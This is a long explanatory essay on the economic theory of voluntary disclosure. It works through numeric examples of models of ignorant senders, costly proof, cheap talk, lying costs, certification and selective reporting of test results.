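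The number of credulous readers matters less to the sender than their influence on the decision it cares about. If a single agency decides whether a product may be sold, only that agency's reading counts, and a sceptical agency can restore most of the pressure to disclose. But when companies sell to the public, and one buyer in ten is credulous while the rest are perfectly sceptical, the worst 9% of sellers still do better by staying silent, by the formula above.

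## When silence is excused

Even if every buyer reasons perfectly, a seller's silence doesn't necessarily mean its product is the worst. The seller may have no test result to show, or showing it may cost more than it brings in. Economists have a classic model of each excuse, and in both models sellers with poor products can use the excuse too.

### Sellers with nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. Fear of helping a competitor can't explain this silence. One possible explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast, and a manager without one can't prove they have none. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended the model in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

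The 200 sellers in the running example were a case of this model, and the same reasoning gives the threshold for any p. Ignorant sellers are a share 1 − p of all sellers, and their products average 1/2. Informed sellers below the threshold are a share p × t, and their products average t/2. Buyers pay a silent seller the average for the two groups together:

price of silence = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

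A seller exactly at the threshold gets the same price either way, so the price of silence must equal t. Multiplying out gives

p × t² + 2 × (1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0

If s is the square root of 1 − p, the positive solution is

t = s / (1 + s)

With p = 0.75, s is 1/2 and t is 1/3, as before.

Smith's Stanford University slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, prove that there is exactly one such threshold for any continuous distribution of product values, and that it is always below the average value. Silent sellers include uninformed ones, whose products are average on average, and informed ones, whose products are worse, so buyers pay a silent seller less than the average value. A seller who knows their product is only slightly below average therefore does better by disclosing.

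| Sellers who are ignorant | Threshold t | Sellers who are silent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1% |

As p approaches 1, the threshold falls to 0 and full unraveling returns, but the fall is slow because s is a square root. If one seller in a hundred is ignorant, ten in a hundred are silent, and nine of those ten are hiding a poor result. To halve the amount of silence, the share of ignorant sellers must fall by three quarters.

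The ignorant sellers matter only because they can't prove their ignorance. If they could, they would do so and sell at 0.5, and silence among the remaining sellers would unravel as usual. Later models vary how much evidence the sender might hold. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that in several of them, unraveling fails when receivers don't know how much evidence there is and the sender can't show that it has no more. Smith adds that the "ignorant" sender could equally be one who doesn't care about the price, or one who knows the facts but has no credible way to convey them. So p is the chance that the seller knows x, can prove it and would want to.

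In this model, buyers pay 0.333 for silence in equilibrium, the lowest price that any belief about the threshold could produce. They would pay 0.35 if they believed the threshold was 1/2, and 0.339 if they believed it was 1/4. Smith credits the general version of this result to Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer.

### When bad news comes from elsewhere

A seller who stays silent at first may disclose later. Jung and Kwon point out that investors can sometimes tell that managers had withheld information. If investors learn of bad news from another source, managers may then reveal that things are not as bad as investors feared.

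Suppose that, in the example with p = 3/4, a safety agency unexpectedly announces that a silent seller's x is at most 1/2. This halves the range of possible values, so the disclosure threshold and the price a silent seller receives both fall from 1/3 to 1/6. A seller that knows its x is 0.25 was better off silent when the price was 1/3, but it discloses now that silence would bring only 1/6. Buyers can then infer that it had the result while it was silent, unless it could have run a test since the announcement.

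The halving also shows that the share of informed sellers who disclose doesn't depend on how good or how varied the products are. Smith proves the same for the normal distribution. He notes that if investors already know which firms are profitable, the theory gives little support to some empirical researchers' argument that profitable firms are more likely to disclose. Investors expect more of a profitable firm and judge its silence against that expectation.

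### When proof is expensive

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) kept the assumption that everyone knows the sender is informed, but made disclosure costly. The cost might be an auditor's fee, or it might come from what others do with the information. For example, a manufacturer might be able to prove its product's quality only by giving away a trade secret, or a lock maker might be able to show how secure its lock is only by publishing details that would help a burglar. Accountants call such information *proprietary*. Dye, in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, defines it as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows.

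In the running example, let every seller know its x and pay c to prove it. Silent sellers lie between 0 and t, so buyers pay t/2 for silence. The seller at the threshold gets t − c if it discloses, so

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

With a disclosure cost of c = 0.1, sellers with quality below 0.2 stay silent and sell for 0.1. If c is 1/2 or more, nobody discloses, since even a perfect product would earn at most 0.5 after the cost.

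Buyers learn more from silence here than in Dye's model. They know that a silent seller's product is below 0.2, whereas a silent seller in Dye's model may have an excellent product that it never tested. Also unlike in Dye's model, a wider range of product quality reduces the share of sellers who stay silent. If x could lie anywhere from 0 to 2 and c were still 0.1, the threshold would stay at 0.2 and 10% of sellers would be silent instead of 20%.

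When both excuses apply, with p = 3/4 and c = 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.44, well above its level under either excuse alone.

### Who gains from the excuse

In Dye's model the average price is always 0.5, because buyers pay what products are worth on average and nobody spends anything on proof. One seller's gain is therefore another's loss. When p = 3/4, the price of a product whose seller stays silent is twice the average value of the hidden products, but only two-thirds of the average value of the ignorant sellers' products. The sellers that conceal therefore gain entirely at the expense of the ignorant ones, and sellers that disclose are unaffected.

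In the model with a disclosure cost, every seller knows what their product is worth, so any losses fall on informed sellers. Compared with when proof is free, sellers whose products are worth less than 0.1 gain, because they get 0.1 by staying silent. Those with products worth between 0.1 and 0.2 also stay silent but lose, because they get only 0.1, and the shortfall is too small to justify the cost of disclosing. Sellers above 0.2 pay to disclose and lose the full 0.1. The average seller gets 0.42 rather than 0.5.

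The missing 0.08 is a pure loss to sellers, since disclosure doesn't raise the average price. Smith concludes that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Whether society also loses depends on the kind of cost. An auditor's time is used up, but a leaked trade secret may benefit rivals and their customers. A higher cost can also reduce the total loss, because fewer sellers pay it. At a disclosure cost of c, the average loss is c × (1 − 2c), which is greatest at c = 0.25 and zero once c reaches 0.5.

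The models also imply different remedies. If buyers can't tell which sellers have tested, a public record of tests would help, even without the results. It wouldn't help where everyone already knows that the seller has the facts and is withholding them because of the cost of disclosure.

Smith suggests how to tell which model fits. When companies black out parts of contracts that they must file with the US securities regulator, they clearly have the information, so the cost of disclosure is the more likely explanation. Drug trials fit Dye's model better, because results arrive at unknown times and a patent holder has less to fear from rivals. Earnings forecasts, the subject of much of this literature, are an awkward case because Smith questions how a firm could have no worthwhile information about its own earnings.

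### Costs that depend on the news

The harm from disclosure often depends on what the sender discloses, so a fixed cost is a convenient simplification. Smith separates two cases. If good news is about the firm alone, such as a cheaper way of making its product, competitors tend to produce less when they hear it. This gives the firm a second reason to publish, and unraveling follows. If good news is about the whole market, such as strong demand, competitors produce more, which harms the firm that published it.

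A firm that fears a new entrant faces the second problem. In a 1990 model by Darrough and Stoughton, which Smith summarises, the firm discloses everything if the market is already thought to be attractive or is cheap to enter, because the entrant will probably come anyway. If entry is expensive or prospects look poor, disclosure can determine whether the entrant comes, so the firm may stay silent. Wagenhofer, in another 1990 model, found equilibria in which the firm discloses only middling news. The best firms may then stay silent as well as the worst, so the single threshold of t = 2c no longer separates firms that disclose from those that don't.

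### One model for both excuses

Verrecchia's survey *Essays on Disclosure* (2001) found no unifying theory of disclosure, only highly stylised models that each dealt with a small part of the problem. *Verifiable Disclosure* (Bertomeu and Cianciaruso, 2018) presents a framework that covers unraveling, disclosure costs, uncertainty about what the sender knows, and senders with several facts to report. In this framework, at most one equilibrium passes a standard test of reasonableness.

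They used it to ask whether a sender could gain from a rule that commits it to more precise disclosure. A rule that only reduces the sender's discretion, so that more information comes out, leaves the sender worse off. But a duty to disclose *unfavourable* information may make the sender better off on average, judged before it learns what its information is.

In the running example, a disclosure rule can lower or raise average income, depending on what it requires. With c = 0.1, requiring every seller to prove its x would cut the average seller's income from 0.42 to 0.40. Suppose instead that sellers below 1/2 must print a warning saying so, at no cost to them. Buyers then know that sellers without a warning are above 1/2, and those between 0.5 and 0.7 no longer find it worth paying to prove more. The share of sellers who pay falls from 80% to 60%, and average income rises to 0.44.

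Bertomeu's preliminary draft, *Truthful Communication Prior to a Sale*, sets out when the usual predictions about disclosure hold. Models commonly make three simplifying assumptions: disclosure costs the same whatever the news, the sender knows everything or nothing, and the sender must report everything or nothing. If at least two of these hold, senders with bad news withhold it, and higher costs or less-informed senders mean less disclosure. If only one holds, none of these predictions holds in general.

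Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, reduce both excuses to a single quantity, each sender's own disclosure cost, which the sender knows and the receiver doesn't. Verrecchia's model is the case where the cost is the same for everyone. Dye's is the case where it is zero for some senders and infinite for the rest, because having nothing to disclose is equivalent to an infinite cost. The cost can also be negative, for instance when silence would bring a penalty.

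They then show that, with the worst possible product valued at 0, unraveling to full disclosure is an equilibrium if and only if no seller's disclosure cost exceeds the value of its product. Buyers then take silence as a sign of the worst product, so a seller discloses whenever its product is worth more than the cost of disclosing. A fixed cost of 0.1 fails the condition because some products are worth less than 0.1. Dye's model fails it because the ignorant sellers' cost is infinite.

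Full disclosure is the *only* equilibrium under a stricter condition. If any price for products sold without disclosure would tempt some sellers to stay silent, those sellers' products must be worth less than that price on average, so that buyers would never pay it.

A cost proportional to the product's value, x, shows the difference. Suppose proof costs a quarter of x. In any silent group with values between 0 and t, the best seller gets t/2 by staying silent and 0.75t by disclosing, so it discloses. This holds for every t, so all sellers end up disclosing despite the cost. If proof costs 60% of x, full disclosure is still an equilibrium, but so is total silence at a price of 0.5, because even the best seller would keep only 0.4 after disclosing.

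Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the silent equilibrium is the more plausible of the two. Suppose a seller asks buyers to treat it as average. Every seller would gain if buyers agreed, so all of them would ask, and buyers would be right to agree. This reasoning applies a test due to Farrell, under which full disclosure is a reasonable prediction only if there is no equilibrium with some silence. The test also rules out some odd equilibria. With a fixed cost of 3 and an irregular distribution of values, Bertomeu and colleagues find three equilibria, in one of which a higher cost leads to *more* disclosure. The test selects the one with the least disclosure.

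Whether a positive disclosure cost produces silence depends on how product values are distributed. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the sellers just above the bottom gain almost nothing by separating themselves from the worst, so even a tiny cost keeps them silent. If disastrous outcomes are fairly common, a positive cost may keep nobody silent. In one of the paper's examples, the products below any threshold, however low, are worth on average at least 1 less than the threshold. The best seller in any silent group therefore gains at least 1 by disclosing, so when the cost is below 1, every seller discloses to avoid being taken for a disaster.

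Bertomeu and colleagues find that full disclosure always becomes possible if sellers can publicly waste money. With c = 0.1, a seller whose x is 0.05 could spend 0.05 on a worthless certificate, and buyers could take the amount spent as the product's value. Nobody would gain by spending more or less. But sellers who do this end up with nothing, and Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that sellers would settle on this outcome.

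### Why firms disclose bad news

In the classic models, nobody discloses news that falls below a single threshold. Real firms often publish bad news, however, and unknown disclosure costs help explain why, because each sender then has its own threshold.

Suppose half of the sellers in the running example can prove x for free and the other half must pay 0.2, and buyers can't tell which is which. The average cost is still 0.1. In equilibrium, buyers pay 0.14 for a product whose seller is silent. Sellers who can prove x for free disclose anything above 0.14, and the rest disclose only above 0.34. Buyers now see some products between 0.14 and 0.2 that would have stayed hidden when everyone paid 0.1, but they see fewer disclosures overall, because 24% of sellers are silent instead of 20%.

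Still, no seller in this example discloses a product worth less than the price a silent seller gets. Sellers would do so only if staying silent were itself costly, which means that some disclosure costs must be negative.

Bertomeu and colleagues estimated their model on 19,060 yearly observations of whether a company's managers forecast the next year's earnings. Better news made a forecast only slightly more likely. By their estimates, a firm whose earnings matched analysts' expectations had about a 34% chance of having issued a forecast. The chance was 38% for earnings one standard deviation better and 30% for earnings one standard deviation worse. A strict dividing line between disclosure and silence would have produced a much larger difference.

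The model fits these figures only if disclosure costs vary widely, with an average of 1.8 standard deviations of earnings and a spread of 4.0. If costs follow a bell curve, as the paper assumes, about a third of firms have a negative cost, meaning they would want to disclose even if it did nothing for their share price.

The estimates reveal little about what those costs and benefits are. Anything that weakens the link between a firm's news and its decision to disclose counts as variation in cost. Smith lists a reputation for being forthcoming and the fear of lawsuits over late disclosure among the reasons for publishing bad news, and both would appear in the model as negative costs. The calculation also assumes that a firm's cost is unrelated to its news. When Bertomeu and colleagues dropped that assumption, the data fit more than one answer, and in some of those answers firms gained from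 disclosure on average.

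## Claims that can be checked only in part

In the models with ignorant sellers or costly proof, anything a seller discloses is guaranteed to be true. Real claims are often harder to verify. Buyers may have no way to check them, may catch only some of the false ones, or may see a certificate that covers only part of what they want to know.

### Why a biased sender can only name a range

Suppose a crane maker knows its crane's safe load, x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The customer hears what the maker says and then chooses a load. She wants to choose exactly x, while the maker wants a slightly higher load, x + b, where b is its bias. The maker prefers a higher load because heavy use brings in orders for spare parts, but only slightly higher, because serious overloading causes accidents that hurt the maker too. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between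 the chosen load and the one it wants. Nobody can check x, and the maker faces no penalty for lying.

Let b be 0.05. If customers believed exact figures, a maker with x = 0.5 would say 0.55. If customers learned to subtract 0.05, the maker would say 0.6, and each further correction would lead it to exaggerate more. Exact figures therefore can't stay informative.

A few well-separated messages can be believed. Consider two neighbouring loads that customers choose in response to different messages. At some value of x, the *cut*, the maker is indifferent between them, so the load it wants, 0.05 above the cut, is halfway between the two. Makers below the cut prefer the lower load and makers above it prefer the higher one, so the lower load can't be above the cut. The lower load is therefore at least 0.05 below what the maker at the cut wants, and the higher load is at least 0.05 above it. Since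 any two loads must be at least 0.1 apart, only a limited number fit on the scale. Crawford and Sobel proved a general version of this result. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof, and the theorem still holds.

The same reasoning gives the widths of the ranges. A customer who knows only the range chooses its midpoint. Since the two midpoints are equally far from a point 0.05 above the cut, the upper midpoint is 0.1 further from the cut than the lower one, which makes the upper range 0.2 wider. Wolitzky (2024) derives the general rule, that each range is 4b wider than the one below, in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. Three ranges of width w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4 fill the scale when w is 2/15. Four ranges would need a total width of more than 1.2, but the scale has length 1, so there can be at most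 three.

| Safe load x | Width of range | Load the customer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2/15 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 2/15 to 7/15 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 7/15 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The ranges widen towards the claims the maker favours because it is tempted to make those claims falsely. A maker with x = 0.45 wants a load of 0.5. The middle message would get it a load of 0.30 and the top message 0.73. Since 0.30 is closer to 0.5, it sends the middle message, which is true. If the top range started at the same point but were narrower, its midpoint would be lower and this maker would falsely claim to be in that range. An admission that the crane is weak can be fairly precise because hardly any maker wants to make it falsely.

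A bias of 0.01 would allow seven ranges, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which tells the customer nothing. With a bias of 0.05, the customer's average squared error is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if she hears nothing. The maker's average loss is this error plus the square of the bias, here 0.0025, so before it learns x, the maker would also gain from being able to prove x.

There are also less informative equilibria, including one with a single cut at 0.4 and one in which customers ignore everything the maker says. Wolitzky describes an argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for expecting the equilibrium with three ranges. A maker with the worst possible crane should be able to confess, because nobody would make that confession falsely. With one cut at 0.4, customers load the worst crane to 0.2. Its maker wants 0.05 and would rather confess and get 0, which is closer to 0.05 than 0.2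 is. With three ranges, the maker gets 0.07, which is closer to 0.05 than 0 is, so it prefers not to confess.

Buyers would learn nothing from cheap talk by the seller in the running example, which wants the highest price whatever its x. But even a seller like this can sometimes make a believable comparison. In an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two products and the buyer will take at most one. The value of each product, and the value to the buyer of buying neither, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. If the seller names the better product, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. She has no reason to lie because she earns the same from either product, though a small secret commission on one of them would give her a reason.

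### Exaggeration when lying is costly

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, keeps the biased sender but adds a cost for departing from the truth. The cost could come from random audits with penalties, from the work of falsifying accounts, or from a plain dislike of lying. Kartik et al. (2007) also mention legal costs, which can also push senders towards vague claims. Kartik assumes that each extra bit of exaggeration costs more than the last, as it would if every lie were equally likely to be detected but penalties rose steeply with the size of the lie.

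His method carries over to the running example. Let a seller that claims some value for its product receive

price − k × (claim − x)²

where k measures how costly lying is. With k = 5, a seller with x = 0.5 claims 0.6. Buyers expect exaggeration, subtract 0.1 and pay 0.5, which leaves the seller 0.45 after the cost of the lie. An honest claim of 0.5 would bring only 0.4, because buyers would still subtract 0.1. A claim of 0.7 would bring a price of 0.6, but the lie would cost 0.2. So the seller lies, nobody believes the literal claim, and everyone knows the truth anyway. Kartik compares this to workers who pay for an education that teaches them nothing because employers would think less of them without it.

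Nearly every seller below the top exaggerates by the same 0.1, which is 1/(2k). At that point, a slightly higher claim raises the seller's cost by as much as it raises the price. Sellers near the bottom exaggerate less, and the worst seller doesn't exaggerate at all.

No claim can exceed 1, so a seller with x = 0.95 can't claim 1.05. By this calculation, all sellers above about 0.84 claim 1, and buyers pay them 0.92, the group's average. Kartik finds that some bunching at the top claim remains however high the lying cost is, provided the best sender's lying cost is lowest when it tells the truth. The bunching occurs because the scale has a top. In the paper by Kartik et al., the scale has no top, and even a tiny lying cost allows an equilibrium in which receivers can work out every sender's true value.

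Higher lying costs make claims more accurate and can also leave sellers better off. If k rises from 5 to 20, the exaggeration falls to 0.025, only the top 4% bunch together, and the typical seller spends 0.0125 on lying instead of 0.05. If k is 1/2 or less, there is an equilibrium in which every seller claims perfection and gets 0.5. When the sender's bias is small, as with the crane maker, Kartik finds that as lying costs approach zero, senders all make the top claim but phrase it in different ways, and receivers learn to interpret each phrasing as a different range.

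Kartik's main real-world example is stockbroking. Analysts whose firms do business with a company tend to recommend its shares too warmly. The more their pay and reputation depend on accuracy, the higher their k. Credulous clients can also restrain an adviser who doesn't want them to overreact to the advice. The crane maker, for instance, would not want a customer to take a claim of 1 literally and bring the crane down.

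In an extension, the sender can also be vague or silent without incurring a lying cost. If the sender always wants to look as good as possible, very high lying costs then produce the unraveling result, and very low ones produce uninformative messages.

### Evidence that is cheap to forge

Sometimes checks are so unreliable that forging evidence is only slightly harder than presenting real evidence. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2022) shows that even this small difference can matter.

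A locksmith's shop can illustrate an example by Lipnowski and Ravid, which Wolitzky sets out in abstract form. The shop assistant earns 1 for selling a basic lock and 2 for a premium one. Each customer is equally likely to need either lock, and buys one only if she is at least 75% sure it is the right one, so without advice she buys nothing. In one equilibrium, the assistant recommends the premium lock to everyone who needs it and to a third of those who need the basic one. Premium recommendations are therefore right 75% of the time, and customers follow half of them. Customers always follow a recommendation of the basic lock. The assistant earns an average of 1 whichever lock he recommends.

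Because she earns the same either way, even a slight private reason, such as wanting to clear excess stock of premium locks, would decide what she recommends, and her advice would no longer depend on what the customer needs. Barton finds that every informative equilibrium of this type breaks down under at least one such private motive.

Barton's remedy is *weakly verified disclosure*, in which the sender can present evidence that rules out some possibilities, but forging it costs slightly more than presenting it truthfully. Suppose the assistant can either show a document proving that the basic lock is enough or show nothing. If the customer needs the premium lock, the document would have to be forged, and even a small extra cost deters an assistant who would otherwise be indifferent. If the customer needs only the basic lock, showing the document and showing nothing are both honest, and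 the assistant chooses between them for private reasons. Customers are as well informed as before, and the arrangement now holds up when the assistant has private motives, provided they are small compared with the cost of forgery.

Vague messages help here because they let the assistant hide the truth without lying. When Barton instead makes every message an exact claim and imposes a fixed cost on false ones, only a few simple patterns of communication remain possible, far fewer than when vague statements are allowed. The model is a short application in a paper about senders who want nearly the same thing whatever the facts, so the forgery cost only has to break ties. It would not deter a seller with a lot to gain from a forged document.

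### Certificates that prove a minimum

A check can also be perfectly reliable but narrow. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) describes such checks by listing which messages each sender may send. The underlying fact has two values, such as safe or unsafe, and the messages a sender may send depend only on how likely it thinks "safe" is after its tests. The sender can prove things about the product, but nothing further about how it ran the tests. Such lists cover cheap talk, full proof, coarse grades, and certificates with a pass mark.

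The seller also chooses its tests freely and in secret. In Escudé's leading example, buyers initially believe there is a 25% chance that the product is safe. They order nothing if their belief is below 40%, place a small order worth 1 to the seller if it is at least 40% but below 80%, and place a large order worth 3 if it is 80% or higher. The seller can stay silent, or it can show a certificate if it is at least 50% sure that the product is safe.

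Suppose a seller can earn a certificate only if it is at least 50% sure that its product is safe. If buyers took the certificate to mean that the seller was 80% sure, the seller would secretly switch to a weaker test that left it barely 50% sure when the product passed. More products would pass, and each pass would still bring a large order. Buyers foresee this, so they treat the certificate as proof that the seller is exactly 50% sure. The seller therefore runs a test that leaves it either 50% sure of safety or certain of danger. Buyers learn everything the seller has learned, so unraveling still occurs even though the certificate is coarse, but they don't learn whether a certified product is safe.

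Unraveling is still guaranteed if the seller has some message that would leave it better off than it was before buyers had any news, even when they read the message as sceptically as possible. The certificate meets this condition because buyers who would otherwise order nothing would place a small order on seeing it. If buyers began at 45%, they would already be placing the small order and the certificate would add nothing. There would then be an equilibrium in which the seller runs no tests and says nothing, and no other equilibrium would leave the seller better off.

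The result also depends on the seller's freedom to test. In Dye's model, some sellers are ignorant by accident, and sellers with bad results can hide among them. Under the same rules about permitted messages, a seller that can secretly learn the whole truth cannot hide this way. If silence brought more than the worst price, the seller would test fully and hide only the bad results, so buyers assume the worst about a silent seller. Escudé notes that silence can keep some value in a model by DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, where every available test might produce nothing to show.

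Better certificates can hurt the seller. In another of Escudé's examples, no claim can be checked, and buyers start at 50%, which earns the seller an order worth 2. The seller learns nothing, says so, and keeps the order. If a certificate then becomes available to sellers that are at least 90% sure, buyers stop believing claims of ignorance, because a seller without the certificate may have tested in secret and failed. The seller now has to try for the certificate, and its expected payoff falls from 2 to 5/3.

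### Three reasons a check can fail

People who say "nobody can verify that" may mean that the receiver can't check the claim at all, that checking costs too much, or that the check gives an uncertain answer. The sender's messages differ in each case. Suppose half of all products are good and worth 1 to a buyer, and the other half are bad and worth 0.

If buyers can't check a claim, every seller says "good" and buyers pay the average value, 0.5. A more detailed claim gives buyers no more information unless the seller also has something to lose from being overrated. Whether a claim can be checked can depend on who receives it. For example, a government institute could repeat a test that an AI developer's customers can't.

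When checking is possible but expensive, the outcome depends on who pays for it. If sellers pay, those with the best products have their claims checked and the rest stay silent, as in the model with a disclosure cost. If buyers pay, some claims will be true and others false. Suppose a product sells for 0.6, an inspection costs the buyer 0.1, and a seller caught lying loses the sale and pays a fine of 0.6. If nobody lied, nobody would inspect, and lying would then be profitable. In equilibrium, buyers inspect half the products that sellers call good, and one such claim in six is false. At that rate, an inspection saves the buyer exactly what it costs on average, because one time in six it avoids wasting 0.6. Doubling the fine would not change the share of false claims, because buyers would inspect less often, but cheaper inspections would reduce it.

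If a check is uncertain, a claim can be true and still mislead. Suppose half of all products are good and worth 1 to buyers, and the rest are worth nothing. Every seller has to take a safety test once, which 90% of good products and 30% of bad ones pass. Sellers that pass say so truthfully, and buyers pay them 0.75. Sellers that fail say nothing and get 0.125, because one in eight of their products is good. A penalty for false statements has no effect, because the seller of a bad product that passed can truthfully say "it passed the test", and a careful seller of a good one can't honestly say much more.

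## Showing only the favourable evidence

A seller that has run only one test has at most one pass to show, but one that has run ten can choose which results to show. Buyers who see five passes must then guess how many tests the seller ran.

If the buyer can't tell that Milgrom's salesman is holding back some of his data, the salesman reports whatever favours a sale and withholds the rest.

### Five passes out of how many?

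Suppose a safe product passes any one test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe product passes with probability 0.6, independently of its other results. A safe product is then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass a single test, and 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 times as likely to pass five out of five. A buyer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the product was safe should raise that to 88% after seeing five passes out of five tests.

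Now suppose the seller has run ten tests and its leaflet has room for five results. It can fill the leaflet with passes whenever the product passed at least five tests, which happens with almost every safe product and 83% of unsafe ones. The same five passes now favour "safe" by only about 1.2 to 1.

| What buyers know about a seller showing five passes | Odds | Chance of safety, starting from 50% |
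|---|---|---|
| It ran five tests | 7.6 to 1 for safe | 88% |
| Nine in ten such sellers ran five tests; the rest ran ten and chose | 4.1 to 1 for safe | 80% |
| It ran ten tests and had room for five | 1.2 to 1 for safe | 55% |
| It ran ten tests and had room for all of them | 135 to 1 for unsafe | 0.7% |

In the second row, "such sellers" means sellers in general, before anyone sees their results. Even a small minority of sellers with hidden tests makes five reported passes much weaker evidence of safety, because an unsafe product rarely passes five tests out of five but usually passes at least five out of ten. In the last row, buyers treat every missing result as a failure, as in the unraveling argument.

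Buyers often can't tell whether a missing result was a failure or a test that the seller never ran. Suppose there are ten standard tests, and safe products pass each with probability 0.9 and unsafe ones with probability 0.6. Each seller has run each test with probability 1/2, and sellers show every pass and hide every failure. A result is then missing for 55% of tests on safe products and 70% of tests on unsafe ones, so each missing result multiplies the odds of safety by 0.79. Each pass multiplies them by 1.5, so five passes and five missing results favour "safe" by 2.3 to 1. If sellers run each test with probability 0.9, the same five passes and five missing results favour "unsafe" by 11 to 1.

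### Share prices when only successes come out

Shin studied this kind of selective disclosure in 1994 and again in 2003, when he applied it to share prices. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025), a survey of the theory, describes the later model. A firm has several projects, each of which succeeds or fails. On each date, its manager may receive proof of how a project turned out. In equilibrium, the manager announces each success immediately and never announces a failure.

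In a simple example, a project is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with equal chances. Each month the manager has a 50% chance of getting proof of the outcome, and announces only successes. The share price starts at 0.5, then falls to 0.33 after one silent month and 0.2 after two. Announcing a success therefore raises the price by 0.5 in the first month and by 0.8 in the third. If managers had to publish failures too, silence would mean only that no proof had arrived, and the price would stay at 0.5 until it did.

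Shin's model also predicts that investors are less uncertain about a firm when its share price is high, because a high price reflects many proven successes. If disclosure were compulsory, a low price could reflect many proven failures, so uncertainty could be low then too. According to Ben-Porath and colleagues, Shin discusses evidence that fits selective disclosure better.

Selective disclosure can also affect which projects a manager chooses. In an earlier paper by the same three economists, a manager secretly picks between a project worth 4 for certain and one that is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0. He cares only about the share price before the true value comes out. If investors expected him to pick the safe project, they would value the company at 4 when he disclosed nothing. He would then do better with the risky project, because he could disclose the value if it was 6 and the price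 would stay at 4 if he hid a 0.

Investors foresee this. If the manager gets proof a quarter of the time, there is an equilibrium in which he picks the risky project and the firm is worth 3 on average instead of 4. The paper finds that such choices can destroy almost half of the firm's potential value, but never more than half.

### Limits on what a seller may show

*The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) shows that rules limiting a seller's choice of what to disclose can sometimes make its disclosures more informative, even though restricting it to fewer results might seem to help it hide the bad ones.

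In their model, which builds on an example of Milgrom's, a product has several features, each good or bad, and the seller has time to prove only one. If sellers pick any good feature at random, buyers learn only that at least one feature is good. In another equilibrium, buyers expect sellers to go down a fixed list and show the first good feature, so a seller that shows the fourth feature reveals that the first three are bad. Sellers follow the list because showing a later feature would make buyers think worse of the product.

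In the ten-test example, a single pass of the seller's choice is almost no evidence of safety, since nearly every unsafe product passes at least one test. With the fixed list, a pass on test 1 favours "safe" by 1.5 to 1. A pass on test 2 favours "unsafe" by 2.7 to 1, because the buyer then knows the product failed test 1, and a pass on test 3 favours "unsafe" by almost 11 to 1. The fixed list helps because buyers know how the seller chose the result, and limiting the seller to one result would not help without that knowledge.

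A regulator could instead name five tests in advance and require disclosure of their results. Five passes would again favour "safe" by 7.6 to 1. Even four passes and a failure would favour "safe" by 1.27 to 1, slightly more than five passes picked from ten. However, buyers would lose any information they could have gained from the other five tests.

The receiver can also choose which evidence to see. In a 2004 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein found that random requests for evidence can help when the sender can't show everything. For example, a seller might claim that its product passed all ten tests, and the buyer might ask to see one result at random. The buyer would catch a seller with nine passes one time in ten. If getting away with the claim is worth 1 to that seller, a fine of more than 9 deters it, and sellers with fewer passes have even less reason to try. Ben-Porath and colleagues consider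 such large fines unnatural in many settings, even though in equilibrium nobody pays them.

An opponent can make a random check unnecessary. In an example the survey adapts from Lipman and Seppi, two lawyers argue over how much damage the second lawyer's client caused. Both know the true figure, but only the second has evidence, and she can show just one item, which rules out one false figure. The first lawyer names a figure, and the judge accepts it unless the second refutes it. If the first lawyer exaggerated, the second would refute the figure and the judge would accept hers instead. The second lawyer can't refute the true figure, so the first does best by naming it.

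### Why biased senders admit to failures

Real advertisements sometimes include bad news. Dziuda (2011), in *Strategic argumentation*, explains this with a model in which an expert may be honest or biased. The decision maker doesn't know how many arguments the expert has for and against an option. An honest expert shows them all, while a biased one wants the option chosen regardless and can hide arguments but not invent them.

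An honest expert rarely has arguments on only one side, so an expert who showed only favourable ones would reveal his bias. A biased expert therefore shows all the favourable arguments and some of the unfavourable ones. Dziuda's 2006 working paper mentions an advertisement for the database program dBase IV, which admitted that the program cost more than its competitors and handled errors less well.

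When a biased expert might have sent the report, the decision maker counts only the favourable arguments and ignores the admitted drawbacks. If she thought better of an expert who admitted to two drawbacks than of one who admitted to three, biased experts would all admit to two, and that report would lose its advantage. She does treat a very balanced report differently, because only an honest expert would send it.

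In the working paper, an expert who sees fewer of the relevant arguments is sometimes more useful. His arguments are a less precise guide to the truth, but the decision maker has a better idea of how many the expert is hiding. Knowing this matters more when the expert is more likely to be biased.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* finds that senders may disclose bad results even if none of them is honest by nature. For example, a new hedge fund trades with its own money before it seeks investors. Its manager can cut off the early part of the trading record but can't drop individual weeks from the middle. Investors don't know when trading began, so even a very long record leaves them with some doubt about whether the manager cut off a worse beginning.

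In this model, a fund's prospects depend on how many more good weeks than bad ones it has had. Some managers include extra bad weeks by starting the record earlier than the point where that difference is greatest, even though starting at that point would seem better for them. Some funds have a record that looks bad from any starting point. If they all showed nothing, investors would think so poorly of a fund with no record that a manager with just slightly more bad weeks than good would rather show everything. In equilibrium, different managers show different records, and investors give the extra bad weeks no weight.

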